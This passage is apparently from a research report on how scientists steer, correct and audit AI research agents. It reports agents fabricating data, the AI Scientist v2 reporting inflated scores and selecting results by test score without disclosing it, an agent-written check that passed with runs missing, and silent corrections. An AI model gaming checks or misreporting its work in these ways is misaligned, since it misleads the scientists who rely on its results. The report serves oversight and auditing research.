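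The most knowledgeable experts overrode the algorithm only slightly more often than the least knowledgeable, 11.6% of the time compared with 10.6%. But the peptides they added were much closer to the ones that met the requirements, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.40. A laboratory therefore can't tell how good an expert's corrections are by counting them.

### Correction by example

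*ChatGPT-powered Conversational Drug Editing Using Retrieval and Domain Feedback* (2023) describes ChatDrug, a system that tries to correct a language model's chemistry without an expert. A user asks ChatGPT to change a molecule in a particular way, and software checks whether the answer meets the request. If it doesn't, the software searches a database for a molecule that does and that resembles the failed answer. It then prompts ChatGPT to try again, giving it this reference molecule and stating that the previous answer was wrong. The cycle repeats until an answer passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

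In *Large Language Models in Drug Discovery*, Shengchao Liu (2026) describes a user who wants a small molecule to dissolve more easily in water. The user works with ChatDrug, a system that uses ChatGPT to edit molecules. ChatGPT first adds an amine group, but the resulting molecule fails the solubility check. Given a similar molecule that passes, ChatGPT adds a sulfate group instead. Liu, one of ChatDrug's developers, reports that the system performed best on all 39 editing tasks in its evaluation, which covered small molecules, peptides and proteins.

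This kind of correction is fast and doesn't depend on a chemist's patience. The reference molecule also gives the model more information than a bare rejection would. But the software can detect only the failures its check covers, and the reference doesn't show why the first answer failed. A chemist might reject a molecule that passed because it would be toxic or too hard to make. The chemist might also realise that the request was wrong, for instance because the drug already dissolves well enough and the real problem is that the liver breaks it down too fast.

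### Waiting for the assay

ChatDrug's software can check an answer without any laboratory work. The experts in He and colleagues' study saw their results at the end of each round because they were choosing from an existing dataset. Most drug projects take much longer to produce results. Before each uptake assay in the Robin project, the researchers grew cells until they covered the wells and then waited another seven days. In the Co-Scientist project, researchers exposed leukaemia cells to each drug for two to four days before measuring the effect. Ordering compounds and repeating failed experiments add to the delay, so a scientist who steers an agent in the wrong direction may not find out for weeks.

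Some mistakes can go unnoticed through several rounds of experiments. Robin's researchers used the same kind of beads to test both sets of drugs, and they used the same assay for the follow-up experiment on gene activity. If a drug helped cells to engulf beads but not the material they engulf in the eye, the results would still have looked encouraging in every round. Finding such a mistake requires a different assay rather than a repeat of the same one. The version in *Nature* adds tests in primary human retinal cells, according to Rodriques and colleagues, which helps to address the earlier reliance on a standard cell line.

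An experimental result may not show which decision was wrong. The leukaemia team chose the statins cerivastatin and pravastatin for their possible effects on cell metabolism. Cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells, while pravastatin had little or no effect. If the team had tested only pravastatin, they might have steered Co-Scientist away from all statins.

Scientists can catch some errors without waiting for another experiment. For example, a second analysis of Robin's data needed no new cells. Such a check is most useful before the agent proposes its next set of drugs, because those proposals build on the first analysis. Laboratories could also test a few of the compounds that the expert rejected to see how often the expert was wrong.

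Knowledge of earlier trials can save even more time. In the Co-Scientist study, binimetinib inhibited three of the four leukaemia cell lines, but an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist at one point proposed the drug for newly diagnosed patients instead, but in a later analysis recommended it for frail, heavily treated patients, who are more like those in the earlier trial. A clinician who knows about that trial can challenge the recommendation immediately, while a new trial could take years to reveal the same problem.

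## Can a person correct an agent's reasoning while it works?

An agent can give a wrong answer even after finding evidence against it. Someone who follows the agent's reasoning as it works may be able to intervene before the mistake reaches a report or an experiment.

### How often agents ignore their own evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) reported on more than 25,000 agent runs. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a small simulated sample by adding reagents. Each model ran in two simple scaffolds (software that gives a model its instructions and tools and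 returns the results).

The findings about reasoning come from 626 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and conclusions in each trace and marked which depended on which. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. In 68% of traces, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26%, the agent revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it.

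A single unused result puts a trace in the 68%, so agents that gather more evidence have more chances to end up there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left evidence unused in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the traces outside the 26% aren't all cases where an agent kept a refuted belief. Unresolved contradictions are a more direct sign of bad reasoning. They appeared in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

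In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the molecule was not an isopropyl ester, but soon afterwards it blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester. A chemist following the run could have objected when the agent reversed its conclusion.

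Newer models still have this problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents running on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. When the researchers altered the data to support a different answer, only 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and 30% kept the old answer. In an example from *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had completed all its experiments, but based it on an incomplete schedule, so the check passed with four runs missing.

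Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents a head start by replaying the first steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks such as training a predictive model, one or two good steps improved the success rate. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, or plan a chemical synthesis, they improved only after receiving almost the whole successful run. The researchers conclude that models need different training. But nobody pointed out a particular error to the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would respond to an expert who did.

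### Editing the plan

The earliest time to correct an agent is before it acts. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AMBIPOM that displays an agent's plan as a diagram. Each box is a step for one agent, and the lines show which results pass from step to step. A user can comment on the whole plan or a selected part, change steps by hand, or have the model merge or split them.

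Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory used AMBIPOM, with GPT-4o as the planner, to repair faulty plans for answering general questions, such as how far apart two athletes were born. For half the questions, they used a simpler version that allowed only comments on the whole plan and basic manual edits. Participants found that the full version took less effort, but they produced slightly better plans with the simpler one.

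That difference may not hold up in a larger group. Participants also checked intermediate results carefully early in a session, but as they tired, they began to accept outputs that merely looked plausible, even though most were experienced users who said they usually verified a model's answers. This decline in checking matters for anyone who reviews plans regularly.

The researchers also ran a test without participants. They damaged correct plans, gave GPT-4o an accurate instruction for each repair, and ran the repaired plans. The table shows how often the repaired plans for arithmetic problems produced the right answer.

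| Repair needed | Comment on the whole plan | Comment on a selected part, rest hidden from the model | Comment on a selected part, rest visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |

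A comment on one part works well when the error is confined to that part. A missing step is harder to fix this way, probably because the new step has to connect to the others. The wording of the comments may also explain some of the gap, since comments on the whole plan named the exact steps to change and comments on a selected part did not.

Participants worried that a comment on the whole plan would lead the model to break steps that already worked. This was rare in the test, where an average of at least 97% of the other steps stayed the same for every type of repair. A scientist who can say exactly what is wrong may therefore do better by letting the model revise the whole plan and then checking what changed.

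Even a good plan can't anticipate every result. The agent that submitted the isopropyl ester had chosen a sensible test and then dismissed the outcome. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system that lets people run a plan one step at a time, inspecting each output and revising the steps that follow. Two participants in its user study checked and edited the agent's list of papers before letting it continue. Others preferred to let the agent run because they could still go back and change its work.

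### Editing memory and interrupting a run

A new instruction may change a working agent's next action without correcting the mistaken belief behind it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong. In 68 of them, evidence against the error was available before the failure became apparent, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 34 runs there was some response to the problem, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next step, kept the false belief and got stuck again in a slightly different way. The same may happen when a scientist only tells an agent to try something else.

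A person can correct the information an agent relies on by editing its stored memory, such as Denario's text files. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues report that Denario sometimes fails to read a dataset and invents one so that it can continue. A scientist who opens the results file before Denario writes the paper may notice the invented data. The scientist would then have to correct the description or location of the real data and rerun the analysis, not just rewrite the results. The developers try to prevent the problem by telling Denario at the start not to create dummy data.

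Scientists also can't use Denario's files to correct long stretches of its work as it happens, because the analysis module usually divides its task into three to eight steps and completes them all before the scientist sees a results file. More frequent checks can catch an error sooner. *TSAssistant* (2026) describes a system that drafts safety reports on drug targets and has experts review each section separately. If an early section misreports what happens to animals that lack the target gene, an expert can fix it before the system uses it in the overall assessment.

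FreePhDLabor's memory is persistent, as Emami and colleagues note, so a scientist who interrupts it doesn't have to repeat a correction, but a mistaken correction will persist too. *MatHarness* (2026) describes a system for computational materials research that partly guards against this by recording each human intervention alongside the agent's own decisions. A researcher who doubts a later conclusion can then find out whether it rests on something a person told the agent.

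An interrupted agent also has to determine how much of its earlier work is still valid. If a chemist corrects the units in one dataset, the agent should redo every calculation that used those data and keep the rest. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent trained for this on examples in which users corrected facts, supplied new files, changed priorities or asked unrelated questions during a run.

A person can also go back to the point where the run went wrong. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) tested a tool that lets users edit an earlier message between agents and rerun the work from there. Participants made 24 edits in eight sessions, most often to make an instruction more specific. Rerunning takes time, but it lets users see whether the edit made a difference.

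All these corrections are easier if the agent has recorded what it believes and why. Agents don't necessarily do this unprompted. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The paper instead proposes a protocol that links every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, so a scientist can see the basis for each change and challenge it.

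Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Steering the model's activations

A more experimental approach changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. These represent what the model has computed so far and influence the next word it writes.

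Researchers can find a steering direction by running a model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the writer questions or accepts an assumption. For each pair, they subtract the activations for the accepting text from those for the questioning text, then average the differences. Adding this average to the model's activations later should make it more likely to question assumptions, without changing its parameters.

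Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they average (4, 1) when the text questions an assumption and (2, 2) when it accepts one, the steering direction is the difference, (2, −1). To apply it at half strength to activations of (3, 3), the software adds (1, −0.5), which gives (4, 2.5).

Karpf, Reth and colleagues applied this method to scientific reasoning in *Metacognitive Steering* (September 2026). They used Kimi 2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, 61 layers and 7,168 activations in the main stream of information at each layer. They derived their directions from records of scientists challenging assumptions, rejecting explanations and changing course while working with the company's research assistant. For each intervention, the team generated a counterpart on the same scientific subject that took a different approach, such as accepting a result instead of scrutinising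 it.

The team then grouped the model's activations at layer 36 by similarity and found three clusters, which they call reasoning states. Scientists named the states afterwards by reading the associated reasoning and observing the effects of steering. Each state has its own steering directions:

| State | What its directions encourage |
|---|---|
| Deliberative | Searching widely, considering speculative ideas and delaying commitment |
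| Methodical | Using controls and measurements, and stating what would disprove an idea |
| Challenging | Enforcing constraints, looking for errors and backing out of a bad approach |

When the model begins a response, a small controller reads layer 36 and identifies the state. In the methodical state it selects one direction, and in each of the others it blends two. If $p_c$ is the weight it gives to direction $v_c$, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength, the activations $h$ at a given layer become

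$$h + \alpha\sum_c p_c v_c$$

The controller makes this change at layers 36, 38, 42 and 48 for the rest of the response. It weakens the change when the activations look unlike those in its training data.

The team could identify the three states from just ten neurons with about 99% accuracy, but they had defined the states from activations in the same layer. The result therefore shows that the clusters are easy to tell apart, but is little evidence that they match the way scientists reason.

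Karpf and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models on two tasks, running each model once per task. The first was an open research problem about controlling a model while it runs. The unsteered model explored several ideas early and then spent most of its time on one. The steered model kept returning to competing ideas, examined one in depth, rejected it and combined what remained into a proposal.

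The second task was to design a rocket that could land using solid-fuel motors, which can't be throttled. The unsteered model soon settled on slowing the descent with rotors. The steered model kept working on the motors, electronics, vehicle and certification together.

These runs suggest that steering can make a model explore for longer, but two pairs of runs can't establish how reliably it does so. The runs also don't show that the extra exploration led to better answers, which Karpf and colleagues partly acknowledge. They didn't test a model given a written instruction to keep its options open, which would be a much simpler way to get the same behaviour. They cite the 68% figure as a reason for their work but didn't measure whether steering made the model ignore less evidence.

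Scientists have little direct control over this kind of steering. They supplied the original examples and named the states, but the controller selects the directions automatically during a run. It can push the model towards scrutiny, but it doesn't identify which belief is false. A chemist who spotted the mismatch in the ester's spectrum would still have to point it out to the agent in words.

The team's own rocket project also relied on people to check the work. It used Columbus-1, a larger system that combines the steered model with long-term memory and a second model that suggests strategy. An employee watched Columbus-1 around the clock and checked its reasoning traces, and two outside engineers reviewed its simulations. The people building the rocket sent Columbus-1 measurements and photographs by text message.

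## Do research agents ask for help when they need it?

A scientist can't watch every step of an agent's work, especially when a run lasts for hours. When an agent finds a gap in its instructions, it can stop and ask, or it can assume an answer and carry on. If it carries on, the scientist may not learn that there was a choice to make until the work is finished. The agent therefore often decides whether the scientist gets a chance to intervene.

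### One question in ten projects

In a study published in August 2026, Emami and colleagues measured how often three versions of an agent asked for help in ten research projects, each running from an idea to a finished report. The projects came from AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

| Version of the agent | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
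| No tool for asking questions | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to seek feedback | 1 | 0.36 |
| The same tool, with an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The first version never asked for help because it had no way to. The second version's result is more informative, because the agent could ask at any time and did so once in ten projects. It tended to make assumptions instead, even when a resource it needed was unavailable. The researchers also saw agents fabricate data or results in this experiment.

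When the agent had to ask before every action, 71% of its questions were requests for an evaluation of its work, 25% were requests for guidance and only 4% were requests for a correction. Three language models classified the questions.

No human answered the agent's questions. Each one received the same automatic instruction to continue, so the agent used up steps asking and learned nothing. The small drop in score, from 0.39 to 0.36, therefore doesn't show that human help hurts. It could also be chance, since there were only ten projects. To measure the value of help, the researchers would have needed answers from a scientist, or at least from a simulated one who knew the project.

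### Copying instead of asking

A better reason for an agent not to ask may be that it can look for the answer elsewhere. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates fluids and rock underground. They removed details from eight task descriptions, cutting the text by about half in the hardest version. The agent could consult a supervisor, played by a second language model that had the full description.

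The agent consulted the supervisor only twice in 64 runs. It read many example files and copied values from similar simulations. The researchers had originally instructed it to prefer inferring missing values, but it asked no more often when they removed that advice.

Copying made some sense, since 15 of the 26 missing values in one of the hardest tasks appeared somewhere in the examples. But the finished files were less similar to the correct ones than when the agent had the full description (about 0.83 compared with 0.92 for one version of the agent). The supervisor could have supplied the missing details, but the agent hardly used the tool, which would explain why scores were almost the same whether or not it was available.

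An agent can't learn what a particular scientist wants by copying an example, which may be why the crystallisation agent that Angelopoulos and colleagues tested did ask about its objectives.

### Finding the gap in a scientific request

An agent can ask a useful question only if it notices that something is missing or wrong. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,142 requests in computational science, made by removing necessary details from well-defined problems or inserting contradictions. For example, a request to simulate air flowing past a cylinder might omit the Reynolds number, which indicates whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. An agent that guesses the number could run a plausible simulation of the wrong kind of flow.

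The model under test could ask one question per turn and had up to 11 turns, including the one for its final version of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and answered from the complete original request. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the final version fixed every planted problem, whether it kept the user's intended task, and whether the model had raised every problem with the user.

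The last check distinguishes corrections the model reports to the user from those it makes silently. If a model detects two incompatible boundary conditions and just picks one, the final request may be correct, but the user never learns about the conflict.

The table shows how often two of the five models passed all three checks.

| Area | Missing details, GPT-5.2 | Missing details, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contradictions, GPT-5.2 | Contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
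|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5% | 13.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Solid mechanics | 38.2% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 91.8% |
| Materials science | 66.2% | 52.3% | 47.1% | 61.5% |
| Partial differential equations | 72.1% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.2 was better at asking for missing details and Gemini 2.5 Pro at confronting contradictions, so a laboratory can't assume a model good at one will be good at the other. The paper's abstract gives 52.7% as the best result for missing details in fluid mechanics, but according to its discussion, that is GPT-5.2's overall figure, and no model reached 30% in fluid mechanics.

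Models had particular trouble with gaps involving numerical settings and the choice of solver, the method a program uses to compute the answer. They resolved only about 10% to 21% of these gaps. Such a setting can change the final results, but a scientist reading those results might easily overlook it.

Silent correction was most extreme in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced a correct final version for 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations without raising any contradiction. Somasekharan and colleagues treat this as a risk to reproducibility, since nobody can check an unstated assumption. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern, because on 80 cases that a person also rated, the judge agreed with the person 87.5% of the time about whether the problems were fixed, but only 71.2% of the time about whether the model had also raised them with the user.

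These models had instructions to look for gaps and contradictions, which an agent in ordinary use may not have. When the researchers simply told Gemini 2.5 Pro to ask whatever it naturally would, it openly resolved fewer contradictions, with a drop of 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics. It handled missing details about as well or better in three of the four areas. Telling a model to look for problems therefore seems to help more with contradictions visible in the request than with missing details.

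Newer models find far more of the missing information. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused 40 of these tasks in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the missing facts and GPT-6 Astra 89%, compared with 68% for GPT-5 mini. These figures count individual facts, so they aren't comparable with the percentages in the table, where a model had to resolve every problem in a case. The same model played the agent and the researcher, which may have made the conversation easier than one with a real scientist. Recovering the facts also didn't guarantee success. With some simulated researchers, GPT-6 Astra obtained every missing fact in 20% to 42% of the cases it failed.

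One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows a good request for help. A biology analysis needed the programming language R, which wasn't installed. GPT-6 Astra reported the problem and asked for permission to use Python instead. The simulated researcher agreed, on condition that the agent accurately label the new statistical tests, because they differed from the approved ones. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, had tended to guess when it lacked a resource. However, the GPT-6 Astra example comes from a test with scheduled reviews, so it doesn't show that the model would stop a long autonomous run to ask.

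Training could make agents ask clarifying questions more often. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding an agent for questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal, not for questions that only sound fluent or polite. Developers can also make clarification a fixed step, as in AutoLabs, so that it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that information is missing.

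### When an answer comes too late

A good question helps less once the agent has done most of the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value, using 84 tasks with something missing from the instructions, such as the goal, the data source or a rule to follow. The tasks involved using software tools, doing office work and repairing code, not scientific research.

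The agents couldn't ask questions in this experiment. Instead, the researchers supplied the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions each model had needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agents had the information from the start or never received it. With three attempts per condition and up to four models, there were more than 6,000 runs.

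The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal, tool tasks | Data source, tool tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

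In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through. One task was to provide data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further information, the models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted a CSV file, two of the three models had to discard several steps. Information about the data source lost value more gradually, probably because agents could find some of it by exploring.

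Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions. The advice is sensible, but the sharp decline comes mainly from the tool tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point fell after the first or second action. In code repair, learning the goal at the 90% point was still much better than never learning it, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. However, some repairs needed only one action, so all five points coincided in those cases and the overall decline looks smaller than it otherwise might. The office tasks provide little evidence about timing because agents usually failed them even with full instructions.

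The researchers also ran 300 office sessions in which agents could ask for help. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task lacked some information, so asking in half the sessions doesn't seem excessive, though the paper labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier".

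GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions (3% versus 11%). Claude may have asked better questions, or it may have been better at the tasks.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about everything would be of little use, because the scientist would spend the day answering it. As an invented example, suppose an agent doesn't know whether to exclude a batch of samples from an analysis. Its best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would waste $500 worth of work. Answering a question takes $20 worth of the scientist's time, including the time to return to other work.

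- If the agent guesses, the expected cost is 0.2 × $500 = $100.
- If it asks and gets the right answer before starting, the cost is $20.

The agent should therefore ask. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong assumption, $L$ the cost of the work that an answer could save, and $C$ the cost of the scientist's time, a question is worthwhile when

$$pL > C$$

With these figures, asking is worth the cost whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 4%. It wouldn't be worth asking about the colour of a graph, which the agent could change later for $5, even if the chance of a wrong guess were 50%.

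The calculation assumes that the agent gets a useful answer. If the reply only tells it to continue, the agent still faces the expected loss of $100 and has also spent $20 on asking. The agent that asked 92 questions was in roughly this position. Asking late is also less useful, because once the agent has done 90% of the analysis, an answer can save at most $50 of work. The expected saving is then $10, which is less than the $20 spent on asking. Asking could still be worthwhile if the mistake would otherwise end up in a publication or a patient's treatment, where it would do much more harm than wasting the work.

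The hardest figure for an agent to estimate is $p$. An agent that doesn't notice it is making an assumption in effect treats $p$ as zero and never asks.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, developed a fuller mathematical model. It separates the cost of notifying a person, the cost of the person's answer and the cost of waiting for it. It also lets the agent search existing records, even after it has sent a question. If the agent has no other work and the person is busy, another search is worthwhile when

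$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the search succeeds, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's answer, $w$ is the cost of each period of delay, $a$ is the chance that the person is available in any period, and $c$ is the cost of the search. In one of the paper's examples, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, the person is available half the time, and a search costs 0.1. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding, so its expected saving is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. After five failures, the chance is about 2% and the expected saving is about 0.07, which is less than the cost of a search, so the agent should stop searching.

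An agent with other work to do may need to ask for help sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. For example, an agent that still has graphs to prepare might send its question immediately, but might search the records first if it had nothing else to do.

A scientist who supervises several agents also has to decide which one to answer first. Wang and colleagues show that no method that gives each agent a fixed priority score always finds the best order. In one example, agent A's task is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while agent B's answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If a third agent has a question only the person can answer, the person should answer B first and let A search the records, because A will probably find its answer and leave the person free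 to help the third agent. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for such interactions cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for deciding when to ask.

In the model, a successful search always gives the right answer, and the agent knows it has succeeded. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery date in an old order, but much less safe for the GEOS agent, which could copy a value from a similar simulation and have no sign that it was wrong for its own.

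## Can scientists find the mistakes in work an agent has finished?

A scientist whom the agent didn't consult during a run may have only the finished paper, and papers written by agents often misdescribe the work behind them. In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences, 135 in all. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded the follow-ups on research integrity, including whether reported values matched recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. Only 21 passed. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the other 114 didn't necessarily reach false conclusions. But scientists have good reason to check a paper written by an agent, and how hard that is depends on what the agent saved during the run.

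### Faults that don't show in the paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which also writes machine-learning papers. They gave both systems the invented task of working out the hidden rule that separates acceptable strings of coloured shapes from unacceptable ones. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a legitimate score should have been no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

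The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs and reported a perfect score in three of them. In these runs, it often used only part of the supplied data or generated easier data of its own, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. A reader who didn't know about the reversed labels would have seen only an excellent result.

A paper can also leave out how the system chose which result to report. Both systems run several experiments and pick one to develop or report. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49% of the time. It had never done so before the swap. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is, and the rejected candidates may appear only in the logs, not in the paper.

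The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for four kinds of fault, first giving it only the paper and then adding the logs and code. For each kind of fault, they used 200 examples, half of which contained it. They had planted some of the faults by hand.

| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
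| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in development | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measure of performance | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best result reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. It received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues explain that logs expose selective reporting because they list all the runs, while code shows whether test data entered the training set.

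Even with the full record, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the examples that had no fault. If 10 papers in 100 had a particular fault, a model with these error rates would find about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so someone would still have to check each warning.

### What an auditor needs

To check a claim, an auditor first has to find the analysis behind it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what an earlier system had actually optimised. It proposes calling an agent auditable only if checking a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Direct links from claims to evidence make checking easier. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a large experiment in which agents recorded the source output file for each of 1.92 million figures in their studies.

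The auditor also needs saved versions of the work, because the final code may not be the code that produced an earlier result. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends recording which earlier output each new one came from, how each output was evaluated, and when a person redirected the project. The auditor can then tell whether a doubtful result affected later work.

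Finally, scientists need to be able to run the agent's code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 projects by research agents and found that 92 lacked something essential for an audit, usually a dataset or a trained model. Of the other 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported results. In eight of those 33, the code contradicted the written account in some way, so reproducing the results didn't prove that the agent had used the method it described.

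Reading the code isn't enough either. In 68 of the 96 projects, the code matched the description, but the results could be reproduced in only 25 of these. A failed reproduction doesn't always mean that the original number was false. In one project, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues' auditing system, ReAgent, obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and correctly recorded the check as blocked rather than as misreporting by the agent.

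### DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and audit agents

Queen and colleagues designed DiscoveryAgent to keep all three kinds of evidence. Each time the director sends a query to another agent, DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint containing the agents' conversations, the results so far, the current report and the system's settings. It also stores successive versions of the code, data and figures, labelled by round and query. An auditor can therefore see what information the agents had at a given step and which files they were using.

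A scientist might ask an audit agent where a number came from or why the director dropped an analysis. The audit agent works in one of two modes:

- **Read-only:** it can search and read the record but can't change it or rerun the research. Scientists use this mode during hypothesis steering.
- **Execution-enabled:** it can also reproduce a result or run a new analysis. It writes to a separate folder, which leaves the original work intact and keeps new code apart from the code under review.

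### Finding altered claims

Queen and colleagues first tested whether an AI auditor could catch false claims about the variable-star project. They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report and altered 25, repeating this with five different selections. The alterations included changing a number, exaggerating an effect, removing a caveat and inventing a validation step. They did the same with reports on that task from Kosmos and a general coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue. The auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

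They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged claims that were really altered. Recall, $R$, is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged. The formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the auditor flags 24 claims and 23 of them are among the 25 altered ones, its precision is 0.96, its recall is 0.92 and its F1 is 0.94 out of a possible 1.

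The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's trace and 0.268 when it had only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would score 0.667. Much of the low report-only score is probably due to the scoring, which counted only the label "misrepresented" as a detection, while a careful auditor with no evidence should often answer "uncertain". The comparison still shows that the auditor needed the trace to tell which claims were false.

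The auditor did less well with the traces of the other two systems, even though those traces often contained the evidence. One altered claim raised the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos caught it, because the relevant summary merely pointed to another file that held the true figure. In the coding agent's report, the researchers removed a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the change because the evidence was spread over separate experiments. Other summaries mixed results from different versions of a model, which made it hard to match each number to its version.

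DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after Queen and colleagues accounted for how hard the altered claims were to detect. But the researchers designed both the system and the test, and half the claims in each report were false. In an ordinary report with far fewer false claims, DiscoveryAgent could flag more true claims than false ones, even with a low rate of false alarms.

### Eight reviewers and one hour

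The second experiment tested whether audit agents help people. Queen and colleagues produced a paper from an early stage of the autonomous protein project and inserted 36 errors, leaving out any that seemed too obvious or almost impossible to find in the time available. They randomly assigned eight machine-learning researchers to two groups of four and gave each an hour to review the paper.

The code group received the paper and the code, and could use keyword search but no AI tools. The audit group also received the checkpoints and a read-only audit agent.

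| Result | Audit group | Code group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 8.25 | 5.25 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 14 of 33 (42.4%) | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |

Queen and colleagues give two headline figures for this experiment. In the abstract, they write that the audit group found 14 times as many errors, which compares inserted errors found per person (3.50 against 0.25). In the introduction, they give a figure of nine times, which compares the share of reported problems that matched an inserted error (42.4% against 4.8%).

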